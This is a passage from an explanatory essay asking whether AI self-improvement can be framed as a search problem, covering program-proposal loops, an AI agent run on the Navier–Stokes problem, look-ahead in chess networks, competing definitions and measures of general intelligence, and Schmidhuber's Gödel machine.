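Even checking only once every ten steps removes nearly all of the waste. Running more unchecked attempts helps much less. If 10,000 agents each made one, the chance that any of them succeeded would be only 23%. Intermediate tests therefore matter at least as much as the number of candidates. They help the model in the same way the clicks helped Simon's burglar. Better proposals also help a great deal, since at 99% reliability per step the model needs fewer than three full attempts on average.

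A proof checker can confirm that a line of a proof follows from the earlier ones, but not that the line brings the proof closer to the theorem. A click on the faulty safe shows both that a step is correct and that it brings the safe closer to opening.

### Proposing programs and testing them

The same arithmetic explains a method people now use to find better algorithms. Suppose someone wants a program that plans short delivery routes. They write a crude first version and a test that runs any such program on a set of maps and adds up the distances, and then a loop begins.

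1. A controller, which is an ordinary program, puts one or more of the best route planners so far into a prompt and asks a language model for a better one.
2. It runs the model's proposal on the maps. Programs that crash or return an illegal route drop out.
3. It stores the successful proposals with their scores.
4. It builds the next prompt from the high scorers.

Sunehag describes the core of this arrangement, a controller that prompts a model, checks the answer and decides whether to try again. Storing the best programs adds the equivalent of step checks. Suppose a very good planner needs five successive improvements, and the model finds each with probability 1/50 when given the previous one. The loop would need about 250 tries, compared with about 312 million if the model had to make all five improvements at once and the chances simply multiplied.

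Newell and Simon would have recognised this as best-first search, which always continues from the candidate that seems closest to the goal. But users of GPS had to list the possible operations by hand, while a language model can propose almost any edit to a program, and its training makes sensible edits more likely.

The loop can also get stuck if no small change improves the highest-scoring program, even when a lower-scoring one could have led to a better program. Keeping several different lines of programs reduces this risk but leaves fewer tries for each. The model doesn't have to change during this process. Sunehag points out that whether we say "the system" has learned something depends on whether we mean the model alone or the whole workflow, including its stored results. The program being improved can even be the controller.

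### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down came from a search with very few exact tests along the way. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, and on a few others. The agents used an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

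The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D. Proving A or B would show that smooth flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. OpenAI suggested each side to different groups, so the search did not depend on guessing which was true.

The staff also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and proved that these equations can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a further-trained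 version of the model during the run.

The group of 10,000 agents that found the proof finished on 5 September. The run's 88 hours count from the launch of the first agents on any of the problems, so the full group probably worked on Navier–Stokes for much less time than that. The agents used 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they must have done most of the work individually.

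OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though the unreleased model may cost more or less to run.

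GPT-6 Astra ran the exact test last, translating the finished proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verifying it. Before that, much of the guidance came from the solved Euler problem, the agents' intermediate results, and people who decided where to send more agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says that OpenAI's mathematicians directed them. The run is strong evidence that a general model can successfully search a huge space of proofs, but weaker evidence that it can manage the search by itself.

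Mathematicians had also found a promising part of the space to search. According to Scientific American, most experts leave out the equations' term for an outside force, but Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that this term alone might be enough to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up the approach with the help of Anthropic's models, and in August they proved that the Euler equations break down when such a force acts. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also uses an outside force. Rumours about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had prompted OpenAI's effort. The company says its researchers and agents did not see that work before it was released, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

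### Wentworth's general-purpose search

In the Navier–Stokes run, people picked the easier problem and carried its solution over to the harder one. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a general search procedure can do this sort of thing itself. He defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for achieving it. He uses the word "search" loosely, since he thinks people rarely plan by generating many complete plans and discarding most of them. For example, someone planning a shopping trip first finds a free hour, then chooses a shop near where they will be, and leaves the exact route for later.

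Because the procedure accepts any goal, it can also call itself on parts of a problem. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can look for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A ten-step search with ten choices per step has ten billion possible paths. If the halfway point is known, two five-step searches can replace it, with only 200,000 paths in total. Even if the procedure has to try 1,000 possible halfway points, the total is 200 million, a fiftieth of the original.

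A general procedure still needs heuristics, and heuristics are usually specialised. Wentworth argues that a system can generate them by *relaxing* the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints and solving what is left. In a maze without walls, for example, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, and its length is easy to calculate. A standard algorithm called A* uses this length as a heuristic. For every square it has reached, it adds the steps taken so far to the straight-line distance to the exit, and it continues from the square with the lowest total. Real routes are never shorter than the straight line, so A* can ignore large parts of the maze and still guarantee the shortest route.

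Wentworth adds that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps in planning a drive between almost any two towns, and checking the calendar first helps a busy person plan either a holiday or a meeting. If this is generally true, a system doesn't need new heuristics for every task, which makes general problem-solving ability much more plausible.

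Relaxation works only on problems with the right kind of structure. If we ignore nine of the ten dials on Simon's sound safe, the remaining problem is to set one dial correctly, and we have no way to test one dial on its own. Wentworth does not expect general-purpose search to solve every problem that has a short description, because some of these problems are NP-hard.

### Does training produce search inside a network?

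Wentworth also expects training to produce general-purpose search inside neural networks. He argues that training favours compact solutions, and that one procedure for many goals is more compact than a separate habit for each.

Ivan Vendrov had already objected to this line of argument. Compactness usually means the length of a program, but a network has a fixed amount of computation for each pass, and search uses a lot of it. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it is in order. With ten items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. A network that used its computation this way would perform worse than one with a longer but faster method, so Vendrov expects training to produce something more like a diffuse bundle of heuristics. He allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities to learn.

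Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly about what "search" means. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, and he calls human problem solving "not very search-like" because people consider perhaps a few dozen. Wentworth regards such enumeration as a crude special case of search. Vendrov's objection is persuasive against the idea that a network enumerates thousands of options in one pass, but much less so against the idea that it works through a few subproblems.

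*Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, adds a reason based on the design of transformers, the networks behind current language models. Within a single pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, which limits how many consecutive steps the network can perform. A network that needs the same routine five times in a row has to learn it in five different places. Writing out intermediate steps loosens this limit, since each new token starts another pass that can use everything written so far.

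According to the essay, internal search would be hard to detect. A researcher can train a *probe*, a small program that predicts some property, such as king safety in chess, from a network's internal activity. But the probe might be detecting the number of pieces on the board instead, and even if the activity does contain information about king safety, the network may not use it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

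Leela's network offers a way to test this, because researchers can switch off the engine's tree search and let the network choose a move in one pass. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues did so with chess puzzles that have a single winning line. They reported three kinds of evidence for look-ahead, which Sandmann and colleagues summarise:

- They replaced the network's internal activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered position. This did unusually large damage when the square was the destination of the player's *next* move but one, the third move of the line if we count both sides.
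- They found a component that carries information from that square back to the destination of the first move. Cutting this single connection made the network much less likely to choose the right move.
- A probe could read the third move from the network's activity before anyone had made the first.

The first two are interventions, so they avoid the problem of a probe that finds something the network never uses.

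In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of look-ahead further ahead, up to the seventh move (the player's own fourth), although a probe identifies that move with low accuracy. In 609 puzzles with alternative winning lines, interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it represents more than one continuation. The results varied a lot with the type of position. The opponent's replies had no clear direct effect when they went to squares not shared with other moves in the line, but probes could still find information about them.

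So training can produce something like a small search. Chess is a favourable case, though, because Leela's network was trained to match the output of a search. It was also trained for one fixed goal in one game, whereas Wentworth's procedure should accept many different goals. Other researchers have found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but that is also a single game.

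In the latest follow-up, Sandmann and colleagues converted the activity after each of the network's 15 layers into move probabilities to see how they changed from layer to layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move ranked first in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The same selection rules yielded 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

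The network still looked ahead in these positions. The earlier interventions had similar, somewhat smaller effects, and a probe could still read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The error arose in the last layers, which favoured safer moves even though most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers shifted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the extra weight on threats had sometimes helped.

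The network therefore contained a working look-ahead mechanism and a competing habit that usually helps. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it predicted a better result for the correct move than for the one it chose, but a single pass doesn't include that comparison. Tree search compares moves this way, and with search switched back on and enough time, the engine recovered the forgotten solutions, though it needed more search than it would have with the second-to-last layer's suggestions.

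## Is general problem-solving ability one property?

Leela's network looks ahead only in chess, but premise 2 of the search argument requires a system that searches well in many unfamiliar spaces. That ability may be a single quantity, as people often describe it, or just a convenient name for a collection of separate skills. The difference matters for self-improvement because a system that gets better at mathematics should also get better at designing AI systems if the ability is a single quantity, but may not if it is a collection of skills.

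Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, list about 70 definitions. Lenat and Feigenbaum's comes closest to the search argument, defining intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks like an immense search space. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter thought most of the others had a common core, which they summarized as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

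### Success in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned that sentence into a formula. An environment is any computable process that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some chosen computer, called the *reference machine*. The weights shrink with length just as the time shares do in Levin's search, so success in a single environment with a 10-bit description counts as much as success in a million with 30-bit descriptions.

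Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine is useless in all others. A crude program that records which actions earned rewards after each observation scores higher, and one that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. In one of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting twice, but a program that considers only the next reward will rest.

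AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or work out any agent's exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity, K, is uncomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls this the major downside of the measure and proposes an approximation for use on real programs.

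The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. It matters little for prediction, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that agents have no such guarantee. For any agent, even AIXI, there is a reference machine that puts by far the most weight on a world that gives no reward forever after the agent's first action, but would have given the maximum forever after any other. The agent then scores close to 0, while the best possible score is close to 1. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the highest possible.

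The difference arises because a predictor sees its mistakes and corrects them, whereas an agent never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. In another of their constructions, AIXI starts out nearly certain that breaking some rule of conduct leads to zero reward forever, so it obeys the rule and never gathers the evidence that would prove this belief wrong. The rigged machine need not be very different from an ordinary one. It can run any program from the original machine with about ten extra bits if AIXI is to break the rule only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

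Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. An attempt to define naturalness by how easily machines can imitate each other failed. The formula still measures breadth to some degree, and with most ordinary machines the table-keeping program would probably score higher than Deep Blue. But the formula's ranking of all agents depends on human choices.

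### Efficiency at learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's score depends on how well an agent does, regardless of how much it knew beforehand. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can give a system skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A table that stores past situations and looks up the nearest match can master any video game if its makers can generate unlimited examples, yet it can hardly cope with anything new. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

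Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. For a chosen *scope*, meaning a set of tasks with a value for each, the score is

average over tasks of [ value × skill × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ].

The sum covers every course of training C that brings the system to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of that course. The other three terms measure information relative to the length of the shortest adequate solution:

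- P, for *priors*, is the share that the system already contained at the start.
- E, for *experience*, is the relevant new information it received in training.
- GD, for *generalisation difficulty*, is the share that one could not get from the starting system together with the simplest program that handles the training examples.

Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge P = 0.2. The first needs experience E = 0.1, so its ratio GD/(P + E) is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second learns less from each lesson and needs E = 1.0, so its ratio is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The first learner's ratio is four times as high, although both end with the same skill.

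In 2019 Chollet thought that deep-learning models were conceptually similar to lookup tables, though he allowed that later ones might generalise better. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that comparison, because no stored example contained them. His distinction between skill and learning is still useful, but a system that could already do a task before training would score poorly on his measure, because it would have nothing left to learn. This is a problem for the search argument, since a system that knew how to design its successor before any training would get a low score despite being the most dangerous case or the most useful one. *On a measure of intelligence (2024)*, a dialogue about his proposal, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that.

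Chollet also argues that generality is a matter of degree, and compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, but no human body could function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small set of points on a map by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and unable to do it in four.

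### Savings over blind search

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure intelligence directly as efficiency in search. (This is the biologist Michael Levin, not the Leonid Levin of universal search.) Their formula is

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the agent's search).

Each extra point in the score means the agent is ten times more efficient relative to chance. To calculate the score, a researcher first has to specify the possible states, the moves between them, the cost of each move, the forbidden moves, the goal and how far ahead the agent can look.

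Simon's burglar needs about 50 billion billion tries on a safe that works properly and 500 on a faulty one if he listens for clicks. If we count the first figure as blind search, listening has a K of 17. Chis-Ciure and Levin's own examples are an amoeba that follows a chemical trail and a flatworm that regrows its head after exposure to barium. They estimate savings from about 200-fold to a sextillion-fold, or a K of roughly 2.3 to 21.

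A flatworm with a K of 21 is not cleverer than a burglar with a K of 17. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K adjusts for the difficulty of the task, because both searches take more tries in a larger space. But the two numbers of tries need not grow at the same rate. If the faulty safe had 20 dials, blind search would take about 5 × 10³⁹ tries and the burglar would take 1,000. His K would rise from 17 to almost 37, although he had learned nothing. K is informative when two agents face the same space, but it is a poor measure of breadth unless someone decides which spaces to include and how to combine the results.

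### Grasp and grind

Sunehag keeps the whole relation between effort and results instead of reducing it to one number. Let w(q, λ) be the least work a system needs to reach performance level *q* on a task when it may receive at most λ bits of outside help. Its *grasp* at a work budget *w* is the set of levels it can reach:

{ q : w(q, λ) ≤ w }.

A system with poor grasp may still succeed by *grind*, at a high cost in work.

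The limit on outside help is essential. In one of Sunehag's examples, a program looks for a single correct string of 0s and 1s by trying them all. Each correct digit given in advance halves the search, so enough hints would make even this simple program look highly capable. When the help is held fixed, a change in the work required reflects a change in the system itself. For instance, if one version of a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 40%, the first needs 22 attempts for at least a 90% chance of success, and the second needs five.

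One system has better grasp than another if it can reach every level the other can, using no more work. Often neither of two systems has better grasp than the other. This table uses invented numbers to show how much computation two chess engines need to play at various levels.

| Level of play | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Club player | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Master | 100 units | 20 units |
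| Grandmaster | never | 60 units |

Engine A is better with five units, and B is better with 50. If two engines can be impossible to rank overall in a single game, two systems that face thousands of different tasks almost certainly will be too. Some pairs can still be ranked, since a new model may do everything its predecessor did with fewer resources.

Legg and Hutter ignore how much computation the agent uses, and Chollet counts the information needed to acquire a skill rather than the work of exercising it. These definitions are coherent, but each requires choosing a reference machine, a scope, a problem space, or a set of tasks and budgets before it can be used to rank systems. General ability is therefore always general over some range of problems, and for the search argument that range has to include the design of AI systems.

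### Is "general" the wrong word?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks it is a mistake to call intelligence general. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that human intelligence "is not general at all", because evolution shaped it for what our species needed to survive. He argues that if it were general, a $30 gadget could not beat people at chess. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that no system can be completely general. He still has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain.

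The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that the argument became public when LeCun used that phrase on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Brains, he said, are "in fact extremely general". He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain's architecture, like that of a large AI model, could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

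LeCun answered with a calculation that assumes the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off, and treats a visual task as a rule that assigns yes or no to every pattern. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A full description of the brain's connections might take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so a brain can implement at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of them, an extremely small fraction. He also granted that a person with unlimited pens and paper can compute anything a computer can, but noted that they would be far too slow at most problems.

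LeCun and Hassabis are each right by their own measure of generality. The brain cannot implement nearly all of the rules LeCun counts, but this matters little because those rules are patternless and no one would want to use them for vision. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, since even Levin's universal search can solve any solvable problem that has a test, given enough time. The search argument needs something between these extremes, which is good performance on the problems that matter for building better AI, using a practical amount of time and computation.

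LeCun and several colleagues have since proposed replacing "general" with "adaptable". According to The Decoder, they argue that a definition limited to what humans can do is not general, and that rival definitions, including Hassabis's, are either impossible to measure or inconsistent. Their proposal, like Chollet's, emphasizes how well a system learns and still requires a decision about which tasks to include.

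### One engine or many tools?

An older dispute bears more directly on self-improvement. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. *Optimisation* here means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in the agent's preferences. Yudkowsky measured it in bits. An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes has exerted ten bits of optimisation, because chance would produce that outcome on average only once in 2¹⁰ tries. *Efficient* means that an agent counts as more intelligent if it achieves the same result with fewer resources. *Cross-domain* excludes specialists such as bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. A person can study both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

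On this view, a few basic mechanisms account for most of the ability in every domain, so improving them improves ability in every domain at once. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky that year, thinks that ability is mostly a large stock of separate tools and bodies of knowledge, built up through many modest innovations. In a 2011 post he compared the idea of an intelligence explosion to a "betterness explosion". The word "better" can summarize many different improvements, but there is no single property of betterness that an engineer could increase. If Hanson is right, a system has to improve thousands of parts to become generally more capable, and no single discovery will make it much more capable.

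Language models give some support to each view. One kind of network, trained by one basic method, can translate, program and prove theorems, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But the network gets much of this ability from an enormous stock of human writing, which developers keep adding to. Sunehag notes that models now also gain professional expertise from purpose-built training tasks. Scale AI, which supplies training material, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved such practice environments. If general ability simply carried over from one field to the next, developers should need fewer of these environments.

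The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on intelligence having one underlying mechanism. He compares intelligence to strength, which has no single mechanism but is a useful summary of grip, lifting, boxing and other abilities because they are correlated. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother by all of these measures, but there is no clear answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because one may box better and the other lift more. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no fact about whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

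Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it becomes stronger still, so a "strength explosion" is at least a coherent idea, and he claims only the same for the intelligence explosion. This is a good answer to people who reject the whole argument because "intelligence" is vague. However, opening the lid takes grip strength, which a runner with powerful legs may lack despite being strong by most standards. Whether an AI system can improve itself likewise depends on particular skills, and the useful question is how reliably systems with other problem-solving skills also have the ones needed for self-improvement.

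### What a common factor is

Psychologists have studied this question in people for over a century. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Astral Codex Ten reports a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and math parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

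*Factor analysis* is a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could account for the correlations among test scores. If one quantity accounts for much of the pattern, it is called a common or general factor, or *g* in human testing. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. For two tests with a correlation of 0.72, that sum captures (1 + 0.72)/2, or 86%, of the variation. For ten tests that correlate with one another at 0.5, it captures 55%.

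Even with a correlation this high, a person's score in one subject can differ widely from what the other would predict. Mathematics scores account for only about half of the variation in verbal scores (0.72² is 0.52). Alexander mentions that Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. That is far above average for someone selected only for his skill at chess, but well below what one might expect from the best player in the world.

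Test scores can have a common factor without a common mechanism, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916. If a mind consists of 1,000 tiny, independent skills and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about 250 of their 500 skills, which gives a correlation of 0.5. Ten such tests produce the same 55% general factor as before, even though the skills are all separate. Hanson's view is therefore compatible with every correlation that psychologists have found.

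*Universal Intelligence* also points out that *g* is compatible with many distinct abilities, which can be pictured as a hierarchy with the general factor at the top and specialised skills below it. Abilities can also correlate because they share causes. Alexander lists schooling, nutrition, age and practice at taking tests, alongside genetic and biological causes. Better schooling raises scores in both history and algebra, but studying only history does not teach a person algebra. The main difficulty in using such data to predict self-improvement is that the correlations compare different people or systems at one time, whereas the search argument depends on one system's gain in one skill spreading to its other skills.

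### Factors in AI benchmark scores

AI researchers have applied the same methods to benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, David Ilić (2023) analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. This factor had a correlation of 0.49 with model size, so size alone explains about a quarter of its variation.

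Ryan Burnell and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors, which they labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, fitted the scores better than one. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because separate factors can be correlated and the number of factors found depends on which tasks and models are analysed. Both studies describe models from several generations ago.

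The remaining 15% in Ilić's analysis could include a few skills that are completely unrelated to general ability. Suppose an analysis covered 20 tests, and scores on 17 of them were perfectly correlated, while the other three were uncorrelated with the 17 and with each other. The largest factor would account for 17/20, which is also 85%. Choosing a good research direction could be one of these unrelated skills, and if no benchmark tested it, it would not even be part of the 15%.

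The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* says how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With *a* = 1, a model two units above that scores 88%. Epoch finds the values that fit all the known scores best, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them.

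The index is useful for tracking progress over time, but it cannot show that general ability is one property, because its formula gives each model a single number by design. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at reading diagrams, the formula gives it a number in between and treats the differences as error. Greg Burnham examined those differences in a 2025 article for Epoch, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He found that the largest component of the scores was general and closely matched the index. The second component separated models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models stood out at one end, which gave the article its title.

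Burnham asked whether the general component exists because skills carry over well between subjects, or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once. Both would produce the same correlations. A company with more money can buy more computation and data and hire more specialists for every subject, and its models will improve in all of them even if skill in one subject doesn't help with another. Models also learn from much of the same text, and many of those on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models. Results from 1,232 models therefore provide far fewer than 1,232 independent pieces of evidence.

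The correlation between tests also depends on how widely the sampled models range in ability. Suppose every score is the sum of general ability and a separate skill for that test, and the separate skills each have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of four points. In a sample that runs from tiny models to the best available, general ability might have a standard deviation of ten points, and any two tests would have a correlation of 0.86. Among the leading models alone, the standard deviation of general ability might be only two points, and the correlation would drop to 0.2. A strong general factor therefore separates strong models from weak ones but may be of little use in comparing the leaders.

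The choice of tests has a similar effect. Designers like tasks that fit into text and have answers a computer can mark. If most benchmarks are like this, the common factor may partly be skill at such tasks. An experiment would give better evidence than another correlation. Researchers could train a model further in only one field and measure how much it improves in distant ones, with the computation held fixed.

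### Broad within mathematics, uneven outside it

OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 tested breadth within one field. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, roughly 9%. The number of attempts makes this more informative than a list of successes, because it also shows how often the model made no reported progress. Still, results on 372 separate problems make it hard to argue that the model had only learned a method for one kind of problem.

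The 9% doesn't measure general mathematical ability, because it depends on which problems OpenAI picked and counts progress that falls short of a solution. It also doesn't show how evenly the successes are spread across the branches of mathematics, or how far they came from understanding rather than extensive computation. Judging the latter would require knowing how much computation went into each problem, including the failures. A later model that succeeded on the same 372 problems with a tenth of the computation would understand them better, but its score would still be 9%.

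Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field because, as LeCun points out (LeCun and Manyika), developers can run a program or check a proof automatically, so a system can rate its own attempts and learn from the ratings. For most other questions, a person has to judge which answers are good. LeCun adds that the range of possible questions is endless, and that a model that has seemed very clever can fail at a basic question because its training did not include that version of it. He considers current systems especially weak at understanding the physical world and planning in it.

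People who build these models also describe their abilities as uneven. In May 2026 The Decoder reported the views of Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models. He said the models were strong at code and mathematics and their reasoning was becoming more general, but they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. The Navier–Stokes proof in September made his claim about breakthroughs out of date, at least for mathematics. It did not show that models can learn from experience, because a model can solve a famous problem and begin the next task without having learned anything from it.

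Hassabis has become more optimistic about when human-level general intelligence will arrive, but he still thinks it requires more breadth than current systems have. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he considered them "nowhere near" that level. By October he expected to see it within two or three years (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). He still dismissed rising scores on the usual benchmarks as optimisation for narrow tasks, and said that true generality requires the full range of human cognition and original thought. He proposed giving a system only the science known before 1901 and testing whether it can reach the results of Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

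That test would show originality in physics, but a system that passed it could still be poor at many other things, and one that failed it could be very good at improving AI. Improving AI requires writing code, where models are already strong and tests are plentiful, but also deciding which experiments are worth the money and judging what their results mean. A system has to be good at everything this work involves, but it does not have to be general in Hassabis's sense. Neither a high place on a benchmark index nor 372 results in mathematics can show that a system is good at the skills they leave out.

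## Can "how to become more intelligent" be posed as a search problem?

Premise 3 of the search argument treats "Which design would be more intelligent?" as a search problem, like opening a safe. To pose it that way, someone has to specify the candidates and the test. Suppose a system *s* would get an average score U(*s*) over all tasks of some kind. The problem is then to find a candidate *c* for which

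U(*c*) > U(*s*).

Once the tasks and scoring are fixed, this search problem is as precise as any other. But nobody can run all the tasks, so a benchmark can only estimate U from a sample. And the inequality has little to do with intelligence unless the tasks represent intelligence well.

### What the candidates are and what a test costs

People could change almost any part of an AI system. Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, a benchmark for automated AI research, lists the architecture (the layout of the network), the algorithms, and how training data is acquired and selected. People could also try new scaffolds or new weights (the numbers a network learns in training). The times in this table are rough.

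| What changes | What one test requires | Time per test |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Running the existing model on some tasks | Minutes to hours |
| Data or method for further training | Training the existing model further, then running it | Hours to days |
| Architecture, main training data or main training algorithm | Training a new model from scratch, then running it | Hours for a tiny model, weeks or months at full size |
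| Weights, edited directly | Running the edited model | Minutes to hours |

Editing weights directly needs no training run, but a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(1.6 trillion) possible settings, and nearly all of them produce gibberish. Ordinary training already searches this space. It works because calculus can be used to compute, for every weight at once, which direction of change reduces the error. Researchers seldom have such a signal when choosing between two architectures or two collections of text, so they have to build models and compare them.

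Even tests that need relatively little compute use many tokens in total. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 186 million tokens, or about 2.1 million per task, to work through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which involve operating a computer by typed commands. That run produces one score for one scaffold.

Premise 4 requires a design that is better at designing, which takes longer to test. Measuring this directly means letting each candidate produce successors and then testing them. If a candidate tries 100 scaffolds and each takes an hour, measuring its design skill takes about four days. If it tries 100 architectures that each need a two-month training run, and there are enough computers for ten runs at a time, the measurement takes 20 months.

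### Proving that a change helps

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) considers a machine, the Gödel machine, that should earn as much reward as possible over its whole lifetime. It can't compare ways of behaving by trying them, because a full trial of one would use up the lifetime. It could instead use a proof to decide in advance which is better.

The machine starts with ordinary software for its task and a proof searcher running alongside it. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software (including the proof searcher), whatever its makers know about the environment, and the utility function it should maximize.

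1. The searcher runs programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time, as in Levin's universal search.
2. Such a program can also propose a rewrite of any part of the machine's software.
3. If it proves that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is, the machine makes the rewrite.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching for other rewrites. The theorem in step 3 therefore means that making this change now is better than waiting for another, which is why Schmidhuber calls the change globally optimal. The proof also accounts for how the change affects all later rewrites, so nobody has to build the successors to learn those effects. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better by the old one's standard.

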